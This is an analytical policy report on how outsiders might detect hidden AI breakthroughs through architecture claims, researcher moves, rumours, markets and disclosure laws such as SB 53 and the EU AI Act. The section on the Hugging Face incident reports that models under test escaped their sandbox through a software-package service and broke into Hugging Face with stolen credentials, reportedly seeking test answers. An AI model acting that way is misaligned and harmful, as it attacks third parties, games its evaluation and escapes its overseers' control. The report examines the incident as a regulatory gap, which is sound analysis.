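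The 64.5-fold saving applies only to attention. If attention accounts for 90% of a model's compute on a very long text, total compute falls about ninefold. If it accounts for 20% on a shorter text, the same saving would reduce the total by only about a fifth. The method could therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to read very long texts without greatly reducing the compute needed for pretraining, which mostly uses shorter ones. Subquadratic also started from another developer's open-weight model, so SubQ's own training compute excludes most of the compute that produced its general abilities.

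News reports disagreed about how much outsiders had confirmed. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reported on June 20 that the data company Appen had confirmed some of the gains, but that nobody had tested the 12-million-token claim. In July, ECOticias' *Perhaps the greatest breakthrough for the future of AI* (2026) reported that Appen had found 98% accuracy at both 6 million and 12 million tokens. The ECOticias report is more specific and matches Subquadratic's account, so it is probably right about Appen's results. However, the 98% figure is for finding one fact, which is much easier than reasoning about a whole document.

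In June, only selected partners could use SubQ. On December 2, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a successor that accepts 4 million tokens, a third of the length claimed in June. Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, so outsiders can now test the model on a full-length input for about 40 cents. In the company's own tests, Savant scored below Claude Sonnet 5.5 on science questions (92.4% vs. 95.6%) and software engineering (66.4% vs. 71%). Savant looks more like a cheaper way to handle long texts than a major advance in capability.

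Other researchers have published different solutions to the same problem. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) and *Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) both organise earlier tokens into a hierarchy, so the model can search a few branches instead of all of them. Whittington's method made one attention layer of an open model 72 times as fast at reading 10 million tokens, with similar accuracy. These results don't replicate SubQ, but they make its general claim more believable. The benefit seems much smaller at shorter lengths. A version Whittington trained from scratch sped up training by only 1.6 times per layer at 128,000 tokens.

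### How to check a new architecture

The checks below start with the cheapest:

1. **Look for the code, weights and training recipe.** This costs almost nothing and determines which other checks are possible. Many people thought an earlier ARC result by Vakde was impossible, but the code is public, so anyone who doubts the latest version can run it.
2. **Ask for an independent run.** The testers should have no stake in the result and should use questions that the developer hasn't seen. They should also test a simple alternative, as Gervais did.
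3. **Test it at larger scale.** Researchers should train the old and new methods on the same data at two or three sizes.
4. **Try unrelated tasks.** A general advance should help with work that its developer didn't have in mind.

| Check | BDH-CQ | SubQ |
|---|---|---|
| Code and recipe | Training recipe secret | Technical report and paid access to Savant |
| Independent run | Co-authors repeated the score | Appen checked the June results |
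| Larger scale | Two sentences in the paper, without figures | Adapted from an existing large model |
| Unrelated tasks | Only ARC-style puzzles | Science, coding and finance |

If a company sells access to a model but keeps its code secret, testers can try the model on unrelated tasks and have results within days, but they can't find out whether the method saves training compute. An analyst who needs to know should ask the company for comparisons of the new and old methods at several model sizes, along with the data and compute used for each run.

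## Movement of researchers, funding and leaks

A company can leave a training recipe out of its papers, but the people who developed it know how well it works. They may quit to build a company around it, raise money to try it on more chips, or tell a journalist. Any of these can happen months before a publication or release, and an outsider can notice them without understanding the method.

Researchers also leave labs, start companies and raise money when there is no breakthrough. In 2024, Kanetkar's *AI labs are fragmenting because of ego clashes and commercial pressures* also cited philosophical disagreements. According to the investment firm Radical Ventures, some investors treat elite researchers as an asset in themselves. These investors expect to recover some of their money even if the new company fails, because a larger one will probably want to hire the team. Some founders also follow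 fashion. Palazzolo and Hornstein's *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors* reported that, after two companies raised billions of dollars for world models, which approximate how objects and people interact physically, more founders were trying to tap the same interest.

Large funding rounds are weak evidence of a breakthrough. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 researcher-led AI companies that raised a total of $40 billion in three years, an average of just under $1 billion each. Suppose one founder in 20 has a breakthrough, and that these founders raise $1 billion 80% of the time while the others do so 40% of the time. A billion-dollar round then raises the probability that a founder has a breakthrough from 5% to just under 10%.

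A breakthrough can even give researchers a reason to stay, because their employer usually owns the method and has the chips to scale it up. They have more reason to leave when their employer won't back an idea, which is more likely while the idea is unproven.

### Companies founded on a different approach

Three prominent researchers have founded companies since 2024 because they believe scaling up current methods won't be enough. The table draws on *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, and on *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, by Kahn (2026).

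| Company | Founder | Founded | Money raised | Shown by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | June 2024 | About $8 billion | No model, product or paper |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | No frontier model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | November 2025 | $1.1 billion | No paper, benchmark result or demonstration |

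Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). That dispute is enough to explain his departure. Fortune (2025) reported him saying he had identified "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on", which describes a direction rather than a result. SSI's founders promised at the start to avoid product cycles, so its silence since then is hardly evidence of anything. Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in June 2025, which is mild evidence against a breakthrough at SSI by that date.

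Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, and press reports put the amount at $5 billion. SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year, and that "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Nvidia said it agreed to the deal after a close look at SSI's confidential research, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), so it knew more than most investors do. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, because SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. The deal suggests that SSI has something that works in small experiments. SSI needs the extra chips to find out whether it works at scale, and compute tracking should be able to detect those chips.

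LeCun had argued publicly for years that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, and set out an alternative in a 2022 paper. In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, a team there published V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on only 62 hours of robot data, it could plan a robot arm's movements. Founding AMI Labs showed that LeCun was willing to bet on the approach, but the approach was already public. FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first frontier model is June 2039, though it warns that text-based leaderboards would barely register progress on world models. A capability index built from such tests would also miss most of that progress.

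Silver wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of human data. He and Richard Sutton argued for this in an April 2025 essay. That October, *Nature* published a paper he co-wrote about a program that discovered its own reinforcement-learning rule, which beat human-designed rules on Atari games. Ineffable was incorporated a month later. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* describes how Silver's vision won over one of the company's investors, which is enough to explain the decision to invest without assuming a secret result.

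Silver has since predicted "extremely strong evidence" for the approach by about October 2027, according to FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be*. A dated prediction is more useful to outsiders than a career move because it can turn out to be wrong. FutureSearch puts the median date for Ineffable's first public technical result, which could be as modest as one workshop paper, at November 2027.

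Newer companies that have released models haven't shown a breakthrough either. Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released a 975-billion-parameter model that entered the Artificial Analysis index in thirteenth place. Reflection AI's first open-weight model scored 30 on that index in October 2026, when a model needed 54 to place fifth.

Anthropic is a better precedent for people leaving with important knowledge. Several of its founders had worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models, data and compute grow. They started Anthropic in 2021, and it became a leading developer by acting on that knowledge. But they had published the scaling laws in January 2020, so an outsider could have learned more, and sooner, by reading the paper than by watching who resigned.

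### The Q* report

On November 22, 2023, five days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Its two unnamed sources said the letter was one of several factors in the removal. Some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough towards AGI. With vast computing resources, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren, which made researchers optimistic about its future.

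Reuters hadn't seen the letter and couldn't verify what Q* could do. The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter. But a week later, Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that something had leaked.

GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems that March, so Q*'s reported ability was not impressive by itself. Q* would be important only if it had reached the answers by a new method that could keep improving.

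There were public clues about what Q* might be. In May 2023, OpenAI had published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which found that a model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained to judge only final answers. In July, Noam Brown, who had built AI systems that played poker and Diplomacy at a high level, joined OpenAI and said he would try to generalize the reasoning methods from those games. LeCun publicly guessed that Q* was OpenAI's attempt at planning and pointed to Brown's hiring. Brown's move was especially informative because he had a distinctive speciality and announced what he planned to do with it.

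An outsider could have made a rough estimate from these clues, starting with the earlier illustrative figure of one real breakthrough in every 200 striking claims. If a leak this specific is 20 times as likely when the breakthrough is real, the probability rises to about 9%. If the paper and Brown's hiring triple the odds, it rises to about 23%. The multipliers are guesses, but a probability around that level seems reasonable for November 2023. It would have justified asking OpenAI for its test results, but not believing that AGI was close. Nothing in the leak indicated when a product might appear.

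Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI now called the project Strawberry and was using it to improve reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, almost ten months after the original report. That is a longer lead time than most signposts provide, but the released model was much better at mathematics and much less dangerous than the leak had suggested.

The Information had reported that Sutskever led the work behind Q*, but he left OpenAI to found SSI before o1-preview came out. Someone tracking departures would have looked for the breakthrough at SSI instead of OpenAI, where it happened.

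### The SSI launch rumour

In August 2026 a similar rumour spread about SSI. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in the company, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Later in August, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, posted that he had access to a model that would be the year's most important release. The commentator Andrew Curran then shared what he called an unverified rumour that a company outside the top tier had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) concluded that the clues all pointed to SSI.

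The next day, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) cited unnamed experts who believed that SSI's model could update its own parameters while reading a document, without the loss of knowledge or safety training that had spoiled earlier attempts. It also quoted a researcher who had tried a model from an anonymous company and was amazed by how much it remembered.

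No launch followed. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lowered its probability that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% in August to 8%. The claim that SSI has made progress on continual learning remains unconfirmed, but it may still be true, since a missed launch date is poor evidence about research.

| | Q*, November 2023 | SSI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
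| Main sources | Two unnamed people familiar with events at OpenAI | Investors and second-hand rumours |
| Company's response | Altman called it a leak | None |
| Claimed result | Solving school-level mathematics | Learning after training, with no test score |
| Related public research by the company | A paper six months earlier | None |
| What followed | o1-preview after ten months | No release by November |

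Of the apparent sources for the SSI rumour, only Baker had named the company. Casado and Curran, whose posts some readers took as confirmation, could have been talking about someone else. Baker and Casado also worked for firms that would profit if SSI became more valuable. The Q* sources may also have had motives, since they spoke during a fight over who should run OpenAI, but their account was specific enough to compare with OpenAI's published research.

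A list of rumoured breakthroughs should record who named the company, what result they claimed, whether they had seen it themselves and what they stood to gain. Two reports that could have the same source should count as one. Even then, the list will mostly contain leaks from companies where people are willing to talk, and their willingness depends partly on how well the law protects them.

### Data on where researchers work

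Analysts can look for less visible signs in three main sources of data. One is research papers, which list their authors' employers, so a database of papers can show that someone has changed jobs. But the change appears only with the person's first paper from the new employer, often many months later, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has published no papers.

Professional profiles reveal moves faster but are incomplete. Ineffable's six new co-founders had updated their LinkedIn pages shortly before Kahn reported their hiring in September 2026. In July, 智东西 found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer, while other reports put SSI's staff at about 50. The people missing from LinkedIn may well include those whose work is most sensitive. Profiles are better at showing broad flows. In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire used them to estimate that OpenAI's engineers were eight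 times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. A research lead could explain that difference, but so could pay, culture or safety concerns.

National talent trackers are even slower. The best known, from the think tank MacroPolo, followed authors at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference from the country where they studied to the country where they worked. MacroPolo published its analysis of the December 2022 conference in March 2024. These figures are useful for immigration policy, but too coarse and late to reveal a discovery inside one company.

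Company registers can give earlier notice than any of these. Britain's Companies House recorded Ineffable's incorporation in November 2025, more than two months before Kahn broke the news of Silver's departure in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). However, the entrepreneur Geordie Rose had set up the company, and Silver became a director only in January, so a search for Silver's name would have given a few weeks' notice at most.

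Transfers within a company would probably be the best data of this kind. If a developer suddenly moves 50 of its strongest researchers from other projects to one small team, it has given up work it valued, and pay disputes don't explain the move. The company knows about such a move immediately, but outsiders usually don't.

Collecting more data on individuals raises legal and ethical problems. European data protection law covers information about identifiable people even if they posted it themselves, so an organisation needs a lawful basis for compiling it. American law is looser, but in 2022 a court found that the analytics company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles. A live list of the few hundred people most likely to know about a breakthrough would also help recruiters and foreign spies. Monthly counts of moves between teams, without names, would provide much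 of the same information at less risk, although a count can still identify someone on a very small team.

### Share prices and prediction markets

Markets can pool information that no single observer has. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian, then at the RAND Corporation, used public share prices to work out that lithium was the fuel in America's new hydrogen bombs. RAND destroyed the paper because it threatened national security. Joseph Newhard repeated the study in 2014 and found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen 48% within three weeks of the large bomb test on March 1, 1954.

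Alchian's method worked because the secret required a physical material, and a publicly traded company sold mostly that material. An algorithmic breakthrough may need only the chips its developer already has. A discovery worth $40 billion would move the share price of a $4 trillion technology company by 1%, about as much as an ordinary day's news. Markets can also react slowly to public information, as they did when Nvidia's shares fell a month after DeepSeek released V3.

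SSI, AMI Labs and Ineffable have no publicly traded shares, and private valuations change too rarely to be useful signposts. SSI's last published valuation, $32 billion, dates from April 2025, because Nvidia invested without disclosing a new one. Even a high valuation might not be good evidence of a breakthrough. FutureSearch's *Forecast Founder Seed Valuations for AI Researchers* estimated what 116 researchers could raise if they left to found AGI companies, which makes sense only because investors pay for reputation before there are results.

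Prediction markets let people bet on an event, and the price of a contract gives a rough probability that it will happen. The event must be one that anyone can check, such as a model's release or its score on a benchmark. The price therefore reflects when traders expect a company to reveal an advance, which could be long after the company makes it. The best-informed people often can't bet without breaking their employer's rules, and the other traders are all reading the same posts. A market on SSI's first release would probably have risen in August 2026 because of Baker's remark, so citing the price as support for the rumour would have counted that remark twice. In a market with few traders, an investor could also push up the price for a few thousand dollars to make a rumour look credible.

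## Disclosures required by law

Outsiders use rumours, hiring and share prices to guess at facts that a company already has on file. Disclosure duties, which legally require companies to report specified facts to a regulator or the public, could replace some of this guessing. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have such duties in force for developers of the most capable models, and New York's begin in January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to file a report when they discover a better training method.

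### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The table summarises the main duties, based on the text of the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

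| What the developer reports | Which developers | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it manages catastrophic risk | Large | Public | Reviewed at least yearly |
| Basic facts about a new model | All; large ones add risk assessments | Public | By release |
| Risks from using its models internally | Large | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
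| Critical safety incidents | All | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report on internal use comes closest to an early warning, because it covers models that the company hasn't released. But it only summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company that had just made training ten times cheaper would have nothing to add to the summary unless it thought the resulting model was more dangerous. The public report on a new model is even less useful, because it has to include the release date, languages and intended uses, but not training compute.

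Developers also have a lot of freedom in what they write. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

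*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

California may soon require more. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that include mandatory standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training as well as before release, and wider incident reporting. They also call for transparency about automated AI research, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect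 Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. The recommendations aren't binding on developers until the Legislature acts.

### The EU, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act requires more technical detail than SB 53. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's design, training methods and training compute, including the reasons for the main design choices. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of which models count as general-purpose, so the duty also covers models trained with far less compute than frontier models.

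Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including safety testing and incident reporting. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

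A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to comply. A company that signs it sends the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk by the time of release. The report describes the training method and how it differs from those of the company's earlier models. Signatories also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. Such dated forecasts are rare among the signposts covered so far, though the companies make them themselves and the public may never see them.

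New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The biggest difference is the deadline for reporting safety incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours, while California and the EU code set deadlines by severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The code's deadlines range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

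Faster incident reports would do little to reveal a new training method. A method can work perfectly for months without causing an incident.

### Proposals in Congress

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the US Commerce Department. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) warned that the next administration might overturn the order and urged Congress to write mandatory reporting into law. Congress didn't, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

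Members of Congress have since put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
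- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Evaluators inside a company would have the best chance of noticing a breakthrough early, since they could see experiments as well as finished models. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it would grow about fivefold in that time. An approval rule like the MONITOR Act's would give the government some warning before the public could use a model, but the developer might already have been using it for months.

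### How a breakthrough can remove the duty to report

Where a reporting duty begins only above a compute threshold, a method that reduces the compute needed can also remove the duty. Take a capability that once required 3 × 10^26 FLOP:

| Efficiency gain | Compute now needed | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 5× | 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
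| 50× | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The larger the breakthrough, the less likely the law is to require a report on the model that uses it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a regulatory trigger partly because it is hard to evade. A developer that uses less compute to escape a rule will usually get a weaker, less risky model. But this argument holds only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", so it no longer applies once a breakthrough changes either one.

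SB 53's definitions reduce the problem a little. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier developer even if its later models use less compute. However, most of its duties concern "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. Suppose a company has an old model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a new, more capable one trained with 6 × 10^25. It would have to assess the risks of using the old model internally, but not the new one. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below the threshold, so SB 53 doesn't seem to require safety reports on them, though Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway.

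The leading companies usually use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model rather than to shrink the training run, so their largest models will probably stay above the threshold. The gap is more serious for companies that are catching up, which could match last year's best model without triggering any duty. It also affects the leaders when warning would be most valuable, because a company first tries a new method in small experiments far below every threshold.

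Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* predicts that the state will have to update the threshold repeatedly, because efficiency often doubles every 16 months. That is slower than most of the estimates discussed earlier. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the Legislature has to pass them. The EU can move faster because the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments. The Act gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for doing so.

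Even if officials reviewed a compute threshold every January, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency made in February would leave it ten times too high until at least the following January. Officials would also have to know about the gain, and the company would no longer be required to make the disclosures that might have revealed it.

### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish has argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish's argument is that relying on that threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI tools, outside regulation. The facts of the case, however, point to a different gap in the law.

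In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests.

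KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED treats OpenAI's test as falling under that exception, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking, not escape. Even if the exception did not apply, the attack would have had to meet the rest of the definition.

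Compute therefore wasn't the deciding factor. OpenAI keeps the models' training compute secret, so they may also have been below 10^26 FLOP, but a threshold of 10^25 would not by itself have made this attack reportable. McCandlish's general point about thresholds is still right, but this incident is a poor example of it.

Outsiders learned about an unreleased OpenAI model because it had helped to attack another company. OpenAI described the model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol when it explained the attack.

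### Triggers that don't depend on training compute

The European Commission can decide that a model below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold has systemic risk because its capabilities match those of larger models. It can consider factors such as benchmark results, the model's ability to learn new tasks, the quality of its training data and how many people use it. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to such a model. But someone has to notice the model first, so designation will usually come after release. This makes the power useful for dealing with a surprisingly capable small model on the market, but much less useful for a method still inside a company.

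Company size is a better trigger for catching methods early, because a large company stays large when its training becomes more efficient. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative that its sponsors submitted to the California Attorney General, lists several possible measures:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
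- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The draft also lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that a commission can adjust. It separately requires that a company control systems with frontier capabilities.

A test based on money raised would include research companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence, which SB 53's revenue test probably leaves out. None of these tests would catch a university group or a hobbyist. This omission matters less because academics usually publish their methods and a small group would need someone else's chips to train a frontier model.

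Regulators could also set a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed thresholds will cover by 2028, and expect the number added each year to rise. A relative threshold would keep that number steadier and exempt older kinds of model. It is worse than a fixed threshold for detecting breakthroughs, because it rises as the largest runs grow. A model that matched the leading model with a fiftieth of the compute would fall well below a one-tenth threshold.

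Anthropic has proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 that would apply only to large developers. Because small companies would be exempt, the threshold can be low without burdening them. A law could go further and require every developer above a certain research budget to report on all its research, whatever the size of its training runs. A company could then avoid reporting only by cutting its research spending below that level.

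### What a useful report would contain

Companies can easily collect much of the evidence that would reveal a breakthrough, but the laws require them to disclose little of it. The EU column includes the voluntary code.

| Item | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in pretraining loss | No | No |
| Efficiency gain each quarter | No | No figure, but a description of changes in method |
| Scores of the best internal models | Only if a risk assessment includes them | By release, as part of safety testing |
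| AI's share of research | No | Whether the developer uses the model to build others |
| Division of compute | No | Training compute only |

Pretraining loss may be the easiest item to require, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves voluntarily. The law would need to specify loss per character, measured on the same secret set of texts for every developer. Given Kaplan's objections, the law shouldn't rely on loss alone.

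**Efficiency gain.** A company could retrain small models with last year's methods and compare them with models trained using its new ones. Doing this at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would take 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, only about 2% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. This disclosure comes closest to measuring a breakthrough directly, but a company could game it by leaving its best new method out of the comparison. An auditor would have to check the methods against those in the company's latest large run.

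**Internal scores.** Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, instead of when they release a model. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises the reasons she gave in a podcast interview. A company that was far ahead could hide its lead by releasing products only slightly better than its competitors'. With a fixed schedule, it would have to file a false report or skip one to keep the lead secret.

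**AI's share of research.** Cotra prefers to measure the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, with little human involvement. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's changes in both January and June, but the share of those that AI also reviews rises from 10% to 60%. The usual measure, the share AI writes, would stay at 90%, while Cotra's would rise from 9% to 54%. She would also like to know how much authority over higher-level decisions companies give to AI, because a change there might matter more for finding new methods than any amount of AI-written code.

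Anthropic has proposed publishing how compute is divided. This would help an observer tell whether progress came from a better method or a larger research budget, which was the main difficulty in interpreting Anthropic's own acceleration.

Someone outside the company also has to check the figures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. California has started to build a legal basis for outside checks. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed laws that set up certification for independent verification organisations and regulate AI auditors, according to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Those organisations would review safety risks, so the state would have to add research speed to their task.

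A quarterly report could still arrive three months after a discovery. Lawmakers could also require faster notice of unusual results, for example within 15 days if a company's methods become twice as efficient in a single quarter. Efficiency ordinarily improves about 1.3-fold a quarter, so a company would rarely have to send such a notice.

### Public reports or confidential ones

SB 53 keeps the most useful reports confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals of incidents, starting in 2027. Cotra thinks public disclosure would be more useful, because researchers are still working out which indicators matter and interpreting them will take open scientific discussion. She doubts that a small agency with too few technical staff could assess the evidence quickly or raise a credible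 alarm. As a comparison, she asks how governments could have contained COVID-19 if nobody else had seen the key data on its spread.

The comparison is strongest on credibility. If an agency asked companies to slow down because of secret figures, everyone would have to trust its judgement, and experts have disagreed over the same numbers in several cases described in earlier sections. OpenAI's loss curve drew useful criticism within days of publication, including the points about tokenizers and training data.

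Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities confidentially to a federal office, which would alert the agencies and companies able to defend against them before the information became public. The proposal is modeled on computer security, where researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before announcing it. If a new AI model can break into hospital networks, for example, an early announcement helps attackers more than hospitals. Kraprayoon and colleagues also note that companies may stay silent because they fear legal liability or the loss of trade secrets.

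They budgeted $8 million a year for the office, with 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks. Fifteen people could do about 25 such studies a year, enough to examine six companies every quarter if they did nothing else. Cotra's worry about staffing is therefore more about skill than numbers. The budget allows $400,000 per person, which is generous for a government but may not attract people who could work at an AI company.

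Cotra has also considered a compromise in which a third party collects the companies' figures and publishes an anonymous total for the industry. She doesn't expect this to protect anyone's identity, because there are so few companies that people could guess. An average could also hide a breakthrough at one company. If one company of six made its methods four times as efficient in a quarter and the others managed the usual 1.3-fold gain, the average gain would be 1.75-fold, which would look like good progress across the industry.

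Kraprayoon and colleagues are mainly concerned with capabilities that someone could use as a weapon, while Cotra wants figures on productivity and progress. Publishing those figures and restricting information about dangerous capabilities seems reasonable for most of what a company would report. Large efficiency gains are harder to classify, because figures on them measure progress but could also help other developers.

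### Trade secrets and the spread of methods

Companies will resist describing their training methods, which are valuable because competitors don't have them. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover the details later, but the archive wouldn't provide early warning of a breakthrough.

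METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that a company can redact heavily even when it has invited an outside assessment. Readers did at least learn that important evidence was missing. A law could require the same disclosure in every report that omits important evidence.

Secrecy can also have a safety benefit. If a new method lets a developer build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, publishing it would let many more people build one. Reporting only the size of the gain can also spread the method, though more slowly, because competitors would learn that such a gain was possible and start looking for it. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview, although OpenAI had kept its training method secret.

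The risk depends on what a company discloses. A loss curve or a benchmark score shows that a company is ahead but gives few clues about why. The size of an efficiency gain shows rivals how much it would be worth to search for the method, and a description of the method makes that search unnecessary. A sensible rule might require companies to report exact efficiency figures to the regulator at once, with broad ranges such as "more than threefold" published a few months later. Inspectors could examine the method itself on the company's premises without taking a copy. McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's compute figures would hurt the company competitively, but thought the issue had become too important to keep them secret.

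Confidential reports can also leak, and AI policy experts often change jobs. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. Nobody has suggested that any of them misused confidential information. But AI companies would often like to hire the people best able to understand a secret report on training methods, so an agency would need rules on what its former staff may do.

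### Insiders as a channel

Employees can tell a regulator what a report left out. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, and it protects some employees from retaliation. Most of the frameworks CSIS compared protect whistleblowers, but it lists New York's RAISE Act as an exception. In the EU, general whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act.

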